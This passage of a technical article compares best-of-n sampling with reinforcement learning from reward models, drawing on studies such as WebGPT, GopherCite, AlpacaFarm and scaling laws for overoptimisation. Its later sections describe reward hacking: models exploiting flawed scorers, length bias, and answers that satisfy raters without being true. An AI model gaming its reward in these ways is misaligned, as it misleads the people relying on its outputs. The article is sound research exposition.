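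The paper also gives an example in which ordinary best-of-n does badly. The starting model has three outputs with probabilities 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average score from 0.09 to 0.24, while a tilted distribution with the same drift raises it to 0.32. The middle output is only slightly better than the worst, but best-of-4 makes it two and a half times as common because it ranks higher. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum only with about 50 candidates, when most batches include the top output.

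### How much each prompt changes

The formula for the drift of best-of-n depends on n but not on the prompt, so best-of-n shifts the output distribution by nominally the same amount for every prompt. Reinforcement learning uses one β for all prompts but changes the model most on those where the scores vary most.

Suppose that scores follow bell curves on two prompts, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Best-of-4 raises the mean scores by 0.51 and 1.54, an average of 1.03. Tilted distributions with the same drift as best-of-4 on each prompt would raise them by an average of 1.13. With a single β and the same total drift, reinforcement learning would drift by 0.13 nats on the first prompt and 1.15 on the second. The mean scores would then rise by 0.25 and 2.27, an average of 1.26. In this example, more than half of reinforcement learning's advantage over best-of-n comes from dividing the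 drift unevenly between the prompts.

Reinforcement learning on raw scores changes the model more on prompts where the scores vary widely. This is useful if the replies to those prompts really differ more in quality, but wasteful if the reward model merely uses a wider scale for some prompts. GRPO evens out the difference by dividing by the spread of the scores. The win rate has the same range on every prompt, and Gui and colleagues' optimum for it shifts the model's distribution of replies equally far on every prompt, as best-of-n does.

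### Training may not reach the optimum

Best-of-n samples exactly from its own distribution, whereas RL fine-tuning only moves the model towards the tilted distribution. Because the same weights serve all prompts, the model may be unable to represent the optimum for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues' proof suggests that no efficient model can represent some targets. Training also takes time, and Ziegler and colleagues' model was still clearly below the best possible reward after two million continuations.

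Many developers stop training before it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance. The penalty can yield a higher proxy score for the same KL divergence, but no higher true quality. When training stops early, the model has followed a path that depends on the algorithm, the step size and the data, and the derivation doesn't show that this path passes through tilted distributions. The theorems therefore compare best-of-n with the target of reinforcement learning, and only an experiment can show how close a particular run came to that target.

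### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

The size of the scores also affects how fast a model learns. If we divide the scores of the four dinner replies by 100, best-of-4 still picks the same replies, but the gradient step that raised the probability of C from 25% to 30.6% would raise it only to 25.05%.

A larger step would solve the problem in this toy case. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a less obvious version of it. They put all reward models on the same scale and measured reward variance, the variance of the scores over texts sampled from the language model being trained. A reward model can rank every pair of texts correctly and still give reinforcement learning almost nothing to learn from, if its scores are nearly equal for texts the language model usually writes and differ widely only among texts it hardly ever writes.

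They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so this minimum becomes ten times as long when the variance falls by a factor of a thousand. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. For a simplified model with one adjustable number per text, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every ranking wrong. The inaccurate model can be fast because it gives one good text a much higher score than all the others. For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

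To test this, the researchers trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. In place of human preferences, they used a strong existing reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of texts written by Pythia and texts from a public dataset. They also compressed the true scores into a version with the same rankings but little variance. The table shows three of the five weaker models and both versions of the true scores.

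| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy, Pythia's texts | Ranking accuracy, dataset texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's texts only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on dataset texts only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed scores improved true quality much more slowly than training with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than the true scores. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner, and true quality sometimes fell.

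After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset texts. An average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models (the five weaker ones and the compressed scores). The researchers built the compressed scores to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. At a given level of true quality, the more accurate reward models typically left the language model closer to its starting point.

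Reward variance depends on both the language model and the reward model. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. In every case, training with the highest-variance reward model raised its scores the most, but that reward model was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise accordingly.

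### Do benchmarks predict which reward model will work?

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of texts. If Razin and colleagues are right, these benchmarks should predict a reward model's performance more reliably in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on its benchmark, then used them for both best-of-n and PPO. Some of the reward models did not match the model being trained, or had learned from a different kind of prompt. These scored well on the benchmark and worked well for best-of-n, but gave worse results with PPO.

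Even among well-matched reward models, benchmark scores did little to predict small differences in results. Six of these models, all based on the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu, had benchmark scores from 59.9 to 68.7. After PPO, the results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. For best-of-n, they ranged from 51.2 to 53.8, and the reward model with the top benchmark score came third. The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RL fine-tuning.

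Low reward variance may explain why mismatched reward models do worse with PPO. Another possible explanation is that PPO changes the distribution of texts the reward model has to score, while best-of-n always draws from the starting model. The benchmark results don't distinguish between these explanations. A high benchmark score is a reasonable basis for trying a reward model in best-of-n, but a developer who plans to use it for reinforcement learning should first test it on samples from the model to be trained.

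## Which method produces better text from the same reward model?

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Stanford ran four experiments in which best-of-n and reinforcement learning used the same reward model and people judged the texts. Best-of-n did better in two, reinforcement learning did better in one, and there was no clear difference in the fourth. The language models are now out of date, but differences between the experiments help explain the results.

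### One trained sample against the best of many

Stiennon and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model trained on summaries written by the posts' authors. They raised the average reward by drawing more candidates in best-of-n and by weakening the KL penalty in PPO. At any given average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality. The paper reports this in one sentence of an appendix without the data, so the precision of the result is unknown. Because the comparison holds reward equal, it doesn't show which method can reach a higher reward.

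PPO moved further from the starting model to earn the same reward. The final PPO model with 1.3 billion parameters had a KL divergence of 18 nats, while the formula gives only 5.2 nats for best-of-512. Best-of-n would need about 180 million candidates to reach 18 nats. In theory, a perfectly trained model drifts slightly less than best-of-n for the same average score, so much of PPO's drift probably did nothing to raise the reward. The real difference may be somewhat smaller, because Stiennon and colleagues sampled the candidates at temperature 0.7 and the formula leaves out the effect of the lower temperature.

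In WebGPT, best-of-n did better. Nakano and colleagues compared each method with single answers from the starting model, which had learned from about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching the web and writing answers. The best of 64 answers won 68% of these comparisons, while a single answer from the PPO-trained model won 58%. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, best-of-64 would beat the PPO model about 61% of the time in a direct comparison.

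The 58% figure depends on how well the starting model was tuned. PPO's advantage looked much larger before the researchers adjusted the starting model's temperature and the number of passes through its training data.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, ran a similar comparison at DeepMind. Their 280-billion-parameter system, GopherCite, reads search results and gives an answer with a word-for-word quote as evidence. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 human comparisons, then used it for reranking and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For the reinforcement learning, they used A2C, a policy-gradient method older than PPO.

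Three raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed both tests, with 90% confidence intervals. Natural Questions contains factual questions that usually have short answers, and ELI5 contains Reddit questions that ask for an explanation.

| Method | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
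|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one sample | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one sample | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Starting model, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% ± 6.7 (best of 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (best of 16) |

Reinforcement learning added about 10 points on each set, while best-of-64 added 30 on Natural Questions and 22 on ELI5. On Natural Questions, best-of-64 came close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence collected by human annotators. It also clearly beat a single sample from the model trained with reinforcement learning on that set, but its advantage on ELI5 is less certain because the intervals overlap.

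Reinforcement learning performed best in an experiment at Stanford. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples of instructions and replies. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of its replies to another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. Crowdworkers evaluated each method by comparing its replies to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

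| Method | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 51% |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% |
| PPO, one sample | 55.1% |

PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-1024 is suggestive but not conclusive, because the standard errors are just under two points. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 1,024 did not improve results, because the reward model's errors cancelled out the benefit of having more candidates to choose from.

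### What the raters rewarded

Some of these gains came from longer answers. In AlpacaFarm, the starting model's replies averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model listed them in one short sentence, while the PPO model explained each one.

Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two replies 62% of the time, and preferred replies with lists 69% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices learns to favour length, so both methods produce longer replies. PPO's replies were 12% longer than those of best-of-16, which may account for part of its lead. Longer replies can also contain more mistakes. The PPO model's history of Berlin, for example, described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether training improved accuracy or knowledge.

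A length limit can have a large effect on win rates. Crowdworkers gave the PPO model a slightly higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% to 52.9%, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. On a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length with a logistic regression. It predicts which summary people will prefer from the two models that wrote the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ stand for the quality of the two models and $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the lengths of their summaries, the prediction has the form

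$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + c \log(L_A/L_B)\big)$$

The constant c measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the preference due to other qualities. This correction reduced the preference for the PPO summaries over the human-written ones by about five points. After the correction, people still preferred the larger PPO model's summaries about 65% of the time. For that model, length explained about a third of the improvement over supervised training.

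The reward model had a stronger bias towards length than people did. When someone improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, and human evaluators preferred it equally often. When the improved version was shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. This bias would affect both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison should correct both for length.

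An answer can also satisfy the raters without being true. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite with best-of-16 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotes it provided, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, the system answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan as support.

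### Why the results disagree

Nakano and colleagues suggested four reasons why best-of-n did better than PPO in WebGPT: best-of-n's greater computation per answer, the unpredictability of web search, the data used to train the reward model, and PPO's need for tuning. The other experiments allow a rough test of each reason, although they differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Uses web search | Texts used to train the reward model | Better method |
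|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | No | Human-written summaries and samples from the starting models, best-of-n and PPO | Similar at equal reward |
| Nakano and colleagues | Yes | Mostly samples from the starting model and best-of-n | Best-of-n |
| Menick and colleagues | Yes | Samples from successive versions of the system | Best-of-n |
| Dubois and colleagues | No | Samples from the starting model | PPO |

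Extra computation per answer helped best-of-n. With one sample each, the RL-trained model beat the starting model in WebGPT and on both GopherCite question sets, so best-of-n needed its additional samples to win there. But more samples don't guarantee a win. In AlpacaFarm, PPO with one sample did better than best-of-1024.

Web search may have given best-of-n another advantage. A model that runs once may run a poor search and find little useful material. Over 64 runs, it can visit many more websites, and the reward model compares the answers afterwards. GopherCite doesn't generate its own searches, but its candidates use different search results, so selecting an answer also selects a source. When the researchers limited it to Wikipedia pages, best-of-64 raised the score on Natural Questions by 16.5 points, from 58.3% to 74.8%. With results from the whole web, the gain was nearly 30 points.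 The intervals are wide, but we would expect this difference if choosing a good source were part of the benefit. Best-of-n also won both experiments that used search and neither of the others.

The evidence is mixed on whether the reward model's training data affects which method does better. In WebGPT, the reward model was trained on few answers from PPO models, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. Nearly a quarter of the comparisons used to train Stiennon and colleagues' final reward models included a summary from a PPO model, and the two methods performed about equally in their experiment. But in AlpacaFarm, the reward model was trained only on the starting model's replies, and PPO still did better, possibly because the researchers stopped it early. Its performance peaked after 40 to 80 of a planned 390 steps, before the model had moved very far from its starting point.

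AlpacaFarm also supports the fourth reason, that PPO needs careful tuning. Dubois and colleagues found that a common way of scaling the advantages made training unstable with small batches, so they scaled the advantages across the whole batch instead. They got much higher rewards by starting PPO's score-predicting network from the reward model's weights, and they tuned the strength of the KL penalty separately for human and simulated feedback. Best-of-n has fewer settings, mainly the number of candidates and the temperature. AlpacaFarm used a temperature of 1.0 for best-of-n and 0.7 for the other methods.

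Dubois and colleagues found that the consistency of the judges also matters. When they replaced the crowdworkers with a single GPT-4 prompt, both for training the reward model and for evaluating the results, best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of its own repeated judgments about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for humans. Consistent judgments are easier for a reward model to learn, so choosing from 1,024 candidates is less likely to turn up a text that the reward model badly overrates. Which method does better can therefore depend on the quality of the feedback.

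A mismatch between the reward model and the language model hurt PPO in *RewardBench 2*, but it is an unlikely explanation here because both models came from the same family in all four experiments.

### Selecting from a trained model

Best-of-n can also draw its candidates from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, this brought little improvement over best-of-n with the starting model. One possible reason is the loss of variety mentioned earlier. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that both methods may exploit the same errors in the reward model.

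Reinforcement learning can raise the average score but reduce variety, so its advantage over the starting model can disappear as the number of samples grows. Suppose the starting model's scores follow a bell curve, and training raises the average by one standard deviation but halves the spread. The best of four samples from the trained model then averages 1.51 standard deviations above the starting model's mean, compared with 1.03 for the starting model. With 64 samples, the averages are 2.17 for the trained model and 2.34 for the starting model.

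The GopherCite results are consistent with this on Natural Questions, where the trained model was better with one sample but worse with 64, though the difference at 64 was only six questions out of 115. On ELI5, the trained model was better for every number of candidates. Menick and colleagues point out that their reinforcement learning used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions, which may have made the model better at explanations than at short factual answers.

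The advantage on ELI5 almost disappears when raters compare the best of 64 answers from each model with highly rated Reddit answers. They preferred the trained model's answers 42.9% of the time and the starting model's 41.7% of the time. On Natural Questions, where the comparison was with human annotators' answers, raters preferred the trained model's answers 44.1% of the time and the starting model's 49.5% of the time. The margins of error are more than seven points, so neither comparison establishes which model is better.

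DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, also from 2022, combined reinforcement learning with reranking. *RewardBench 2* cites it as an example of training with a reward model, and Dubois and colleagues cite it as an example of best-of-n.

A developer who plans to use best-of-n after training can choose a training objective that accounts for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each sample for its own score, so it does little to keep a group of samples varied. Nakano and colleagues proposed adapting the objective to best-of-n performance. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this by optimising max@k, the expected highest score among k samples. This objective can reward risky answers as long as one of them is likely to be very good.

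The reward model's score can also be used to decide when the system should decline to answer. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite reply "I don't know" when its highest-scoring answer fell below a threshold. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, its success rate rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score was better for deciding when to abstain than the probability the language model gave its answer. A developer who uses reinforcement learning can do the same, but would have to keep running the reward model after training.

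### QAlign and direct preference optimisation

A 2025 comparison used QAlign, a method from *Sample, Don't Search* that approaches the same target as reinforcement learning by sampling. QAlign builds a chain of replies to one prompt.

1. Sample a complete reply from the starting model.
2. Choose a random position in the reply, keep the text before it and have the starting model rewrite the rest.
3. Accept or reject the new reply $y'$ in place of the old reply y, then return to step 2.

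The probability of accepting the new reply is

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(x,y') - r(x,y))/\beta}\; \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where |y| is the length of reply y. The ratio of lengths corrects for the random choice of position. Leaving it aside, a new reply with a higher score is always accepted. With β = 1, a reply that scores 2.2 points lower than the old one is accepted about 11% of the time.

After enough rounds, replies appear in the chain as often as they would under the tilted distribution. As QAlign generates more text, it approximates this same distribution more closely, whereas best-of-n drifts further from the starting model. At the end, QAlign returns the most common final answer in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, the reply that shares the most wording with the others.

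The study compared QAlign with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also aims at the tilted distribution. Rearranging the formula for that distribution gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Z is the same for two replies to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

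$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of sampling and scoring new texts, so it is an imperfect substitute for reinforcement learning. In AlpacaFarm's simulated evaluation, DPO and PPO both had a win rate of 46.8%.

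The experiment used the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The starting model had only supervised fine-tuning. The DPO version was trained further on 271,000 comparisons, the same ones used to train the reward model. Each method generated 1,024 solutions per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for IFEval, of instructions followed.

| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Majority vote weighted by reward | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
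|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Best-of-n had the lowest average, nearly nine points below a simple majority vote that ignores the reward model. But it had done better with fewer candidates. The 1,024 used here were too many for this reward model, so the table understates what best-of-n can do with a better choice of n. In a separate test on school mathematics with a specialised reward model, best-of-n beat QAlign at moderate budgets, but its accuracy fell at larger ones.

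QAlign's average score was 1.5 points higher than the DPO model's. The whole advantage came from TruthfulQA and MATH500, which contains harder mathematics problems. The DPO model was ahead by less than a point on the other three tests. This supports the theory that sampling and training can reach similar results when they have the same target. But the DPO model also took a majority vote over 1,024 samples, so the experiment doesn't show how QAlign compares with a single reply from the DPO model, which is what a chat user would normally see.

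### Comparisons with automatic scores

Other recent work uses automatic scores rather than human judgments. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write programs that draw pictures. It measured the highest score in each group of candidates, so selection errors could not lower the best-of-n results. Reinforcement learning raised this score at every group size, although its advantage shrank as the groups grew. By extending the trend in a straight line, the paper estimated that an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million candidates to match later ones. The extrapolation is very long, but it suggests that training had a large advantage at any practical number of samples.

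*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) proposes comparing the methods by how many samples from the starting model one sample from the trained model is worth. The paper studies image generation, but the measure also works for text. According to human judges, one PPO reply in AlpacaFarm was worth more than 1,024 samples, while one answer from the trained model in WebGPT or GopherCite was worth fewer than 64. The paper also cites evidence that the choice of judge can reverse a comparison, as it did in AlpacaFarm.

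None of these text experiments gives selection and training the same total computation. *Sample, Don't Search* equalises the computation used to answer questions, but leaves out the roughly $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations needed to train the DPO model. The earlier experiments either compared one sample from a trained model with many from an untrained one, or took the same number of samples from both models without counting the computation used for training.

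*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) matched the number of training samples in some comparisons, but both methods it compared change the model's weights. They were GRPO and fine-tuning on samples that had passed an automatic check. On a synthetic counting task with a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 8.4 points higher after training on easy problems and 9.2 points higher after training on a mixture. Poor tuning of the selection method is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chaudhry searched over 27 settings for that method and used an existing recipe unchanged for GRPO. The result favors reinforcement learning over training on selected samples, but it doesn't test best-of-n at the time of use.

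## What happens when the scorer is wrong?

In AlpacaFarm, people liked the best of 1,024 replies no more than the best of 16, because a larger pool also gave the reward model more replies to overrate. Reinforcement learning can fail similarly when the model learns to write whatever the reward model overrates. Both failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy score (the one the developer optimises) keeps rising while the gold score (the true quality) levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

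### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for both methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to steer a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, through either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

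With both methods, the gold score typically rose, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Each method has its own constants a and b. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means that overoptimisation sets in sooner. (The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

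Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). The gold score is back at its starting level when d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, a − b − b log d = 0, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

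Here the gain disappears at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (these numbers are invented). The gold score then peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates the score is still 93% of its peak, and it would take roughly 200 billion to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.48, at 55 nats.

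Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fitted when they tested it on 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from steering because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

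PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. This makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing the two methods, since a model can change in many ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, which agrees with what Stiennon and colleagues found with human judges. At first, PPO needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak in the gold score.

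By this measure, reinforcement learning made better use of a flawed scorer than best-of-n did. But the gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice, and PPO ran mostly on default settings.

### Noise with light tails

The simplest model of a flawed scorer is that the proxy score equals the true quality plus random noise. Suppose that both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. A text with a high score then probably has good quality and lucky noise. The expected quality rises with the score, but only by this fraction of the rise in score:

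$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, best-of-64 raises the score by 3.31 and the quality by 1.66, whereas a perfect scorer would have raised the quality by 2.34. The noise makes the gain smaller, but adding candidates keeps raising the gold score.

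Because the gold score did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must also have been happening. Their main explanation is that optimisation produces texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### Noise with heavy tails

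Very large scoring errors can also make quality fall, even when they are unrelated to quality. Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains an exploit, a feature that makes the scorer overrate it enormously. Exploits are equally common in good and bad texts, and the size of the error varies so much that it alone determines which text with an exploit scores highest. The scorer is otherwise perfect, and quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

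| Candidates | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.2 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.1 |

Quality peaks at about 2.3 with around 140 candidates. Beyond that, the growing chance of an exploit outweighs the benefit of having more candidates to choose from, and eventually the selected text is no better than a random one.

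Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. They model selection as keeping only texts whose score exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the remaining texts returns to that of the starting model. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

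A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. Suppose a text starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 10,000 points above average. Raising its probability to one in 1,000 adds about 10 points to the average score, yet the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. The penalty is small because KL divergence averages over all the texts the model produces, and 99.9% of them are almost exactly as likely as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but they don't prove that training would find it.

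When two public reward models were tested for heavy tails, their scores mostly looked like bell curves, including the scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. The tests also included a direct search for strings of tokens with very high scores. A model that used the best of these strings in 1% of its replies would have drifted by 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so a worse exploit may exist.

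If the errors have light tails, overoptimisation must have another cause, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the scorer is accurate except on middling texts, those within one standard deviation of average quality. Its errors on those texts are unbiased and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then nearly always belong to middling texts with lucky errors, so however strict the selection becomes, it can't reliably find a text more than one standard deviation better than average.

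Scoring errors do more harm when they favor bad texts. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a generator with 16 common outputs, whose quality ran from 0.55 to 0.85, and eight rare ones, with quality from 0.05 to 0.25. The scorer added 0.65 to the scores of the rare outputs, which together made up 4% of samples. Compared with a single sample, best-of-8 raised average quality by 0.07, but best-of-256 lowered it by 0.39.

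### Theories of best-of-n with a flawed scorer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. They assume that each text has a true numerical reward, and they measure the reward model's error ε as the root of its mean squared error over samples from the starting model. For comparison they take a better model π\* and define its coverage coefficient as

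$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A large C means that the starting model seldom writes the texts π\* prefers. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π\* by at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

once n is large enough relative to C. The first term covers the risk that no good text is among the candidates, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers errors in the scores. Best-of-n makes no text more than n times as common, so the mean squared error on winners can be at most n times that on ordinary samples, and its root at most √n times as large.

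The best n balances the two terms. The shortfall is then about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring constants, R and logarithms. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't improve on this dependence on ε in the worst case. The theoretical minimum for any method is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$, which is smaller when the error is small. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 0.12 and 0.04.

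Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the minimum up to a constant. It gives each text a weight

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and accepts samples from the starting model with probability proportional to their weight. The algorithm uses a first batch of samples to set λ so that the weights average 1. For the four replies to the dinner invitation with β = 1, λ is −0.33. The courteous refusal (C) then has a probability of 73%, "I can't come that day" 18%, "I'll see what I can do" 8%, and "No" zero.

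These weights rise linearly with the score, whereas the tilted distribution's weights rise exponentially, so a text with a hugely inflated score gains less. They come from replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals half of C − 1, with C computed for the steered model. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million text became a one-in-1,000 text, this divergence is 0.5, while the KL divergence is 0.006. The method is pessimistic because it treats high scores on rare texts as possibly mistaken.

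The pessimistic method also separates the strength of steering from the amount of computation. In best-of-n, n controls both. Here, β sets the target, and drawing more samples only approximates that target better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that as the number of samples grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while their method's rose and then levelled off.

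Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal, because by their measures, win rate and misordered pairs, it is optimal when n is well tuned. They add that the pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse by win rate. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method, either by getting better results or by using fewer samples.

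The two theories make different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. Multiplying every score by 10 has no effect on best-of-n but changes the squared error, so squared error is an odd way to judge a scorer that only ranks texts. But a disastrous reply counts as just one loss in a win rate. A developer who worries about rare but very bad outputs has reason to prefer a measure that reflects how bad they are.

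Both sides agree that best-of-n fails when n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalises the following quantity, where M is a limit the developer chooses:

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \max\big(0,\; \pi(y) - M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

This is how much probability the steered model gives to texts beyond M times their starting probability. The variant provably keeps the optimal win rate, without its performance declining as the number of samples grows.

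### Choosing the number of candidates

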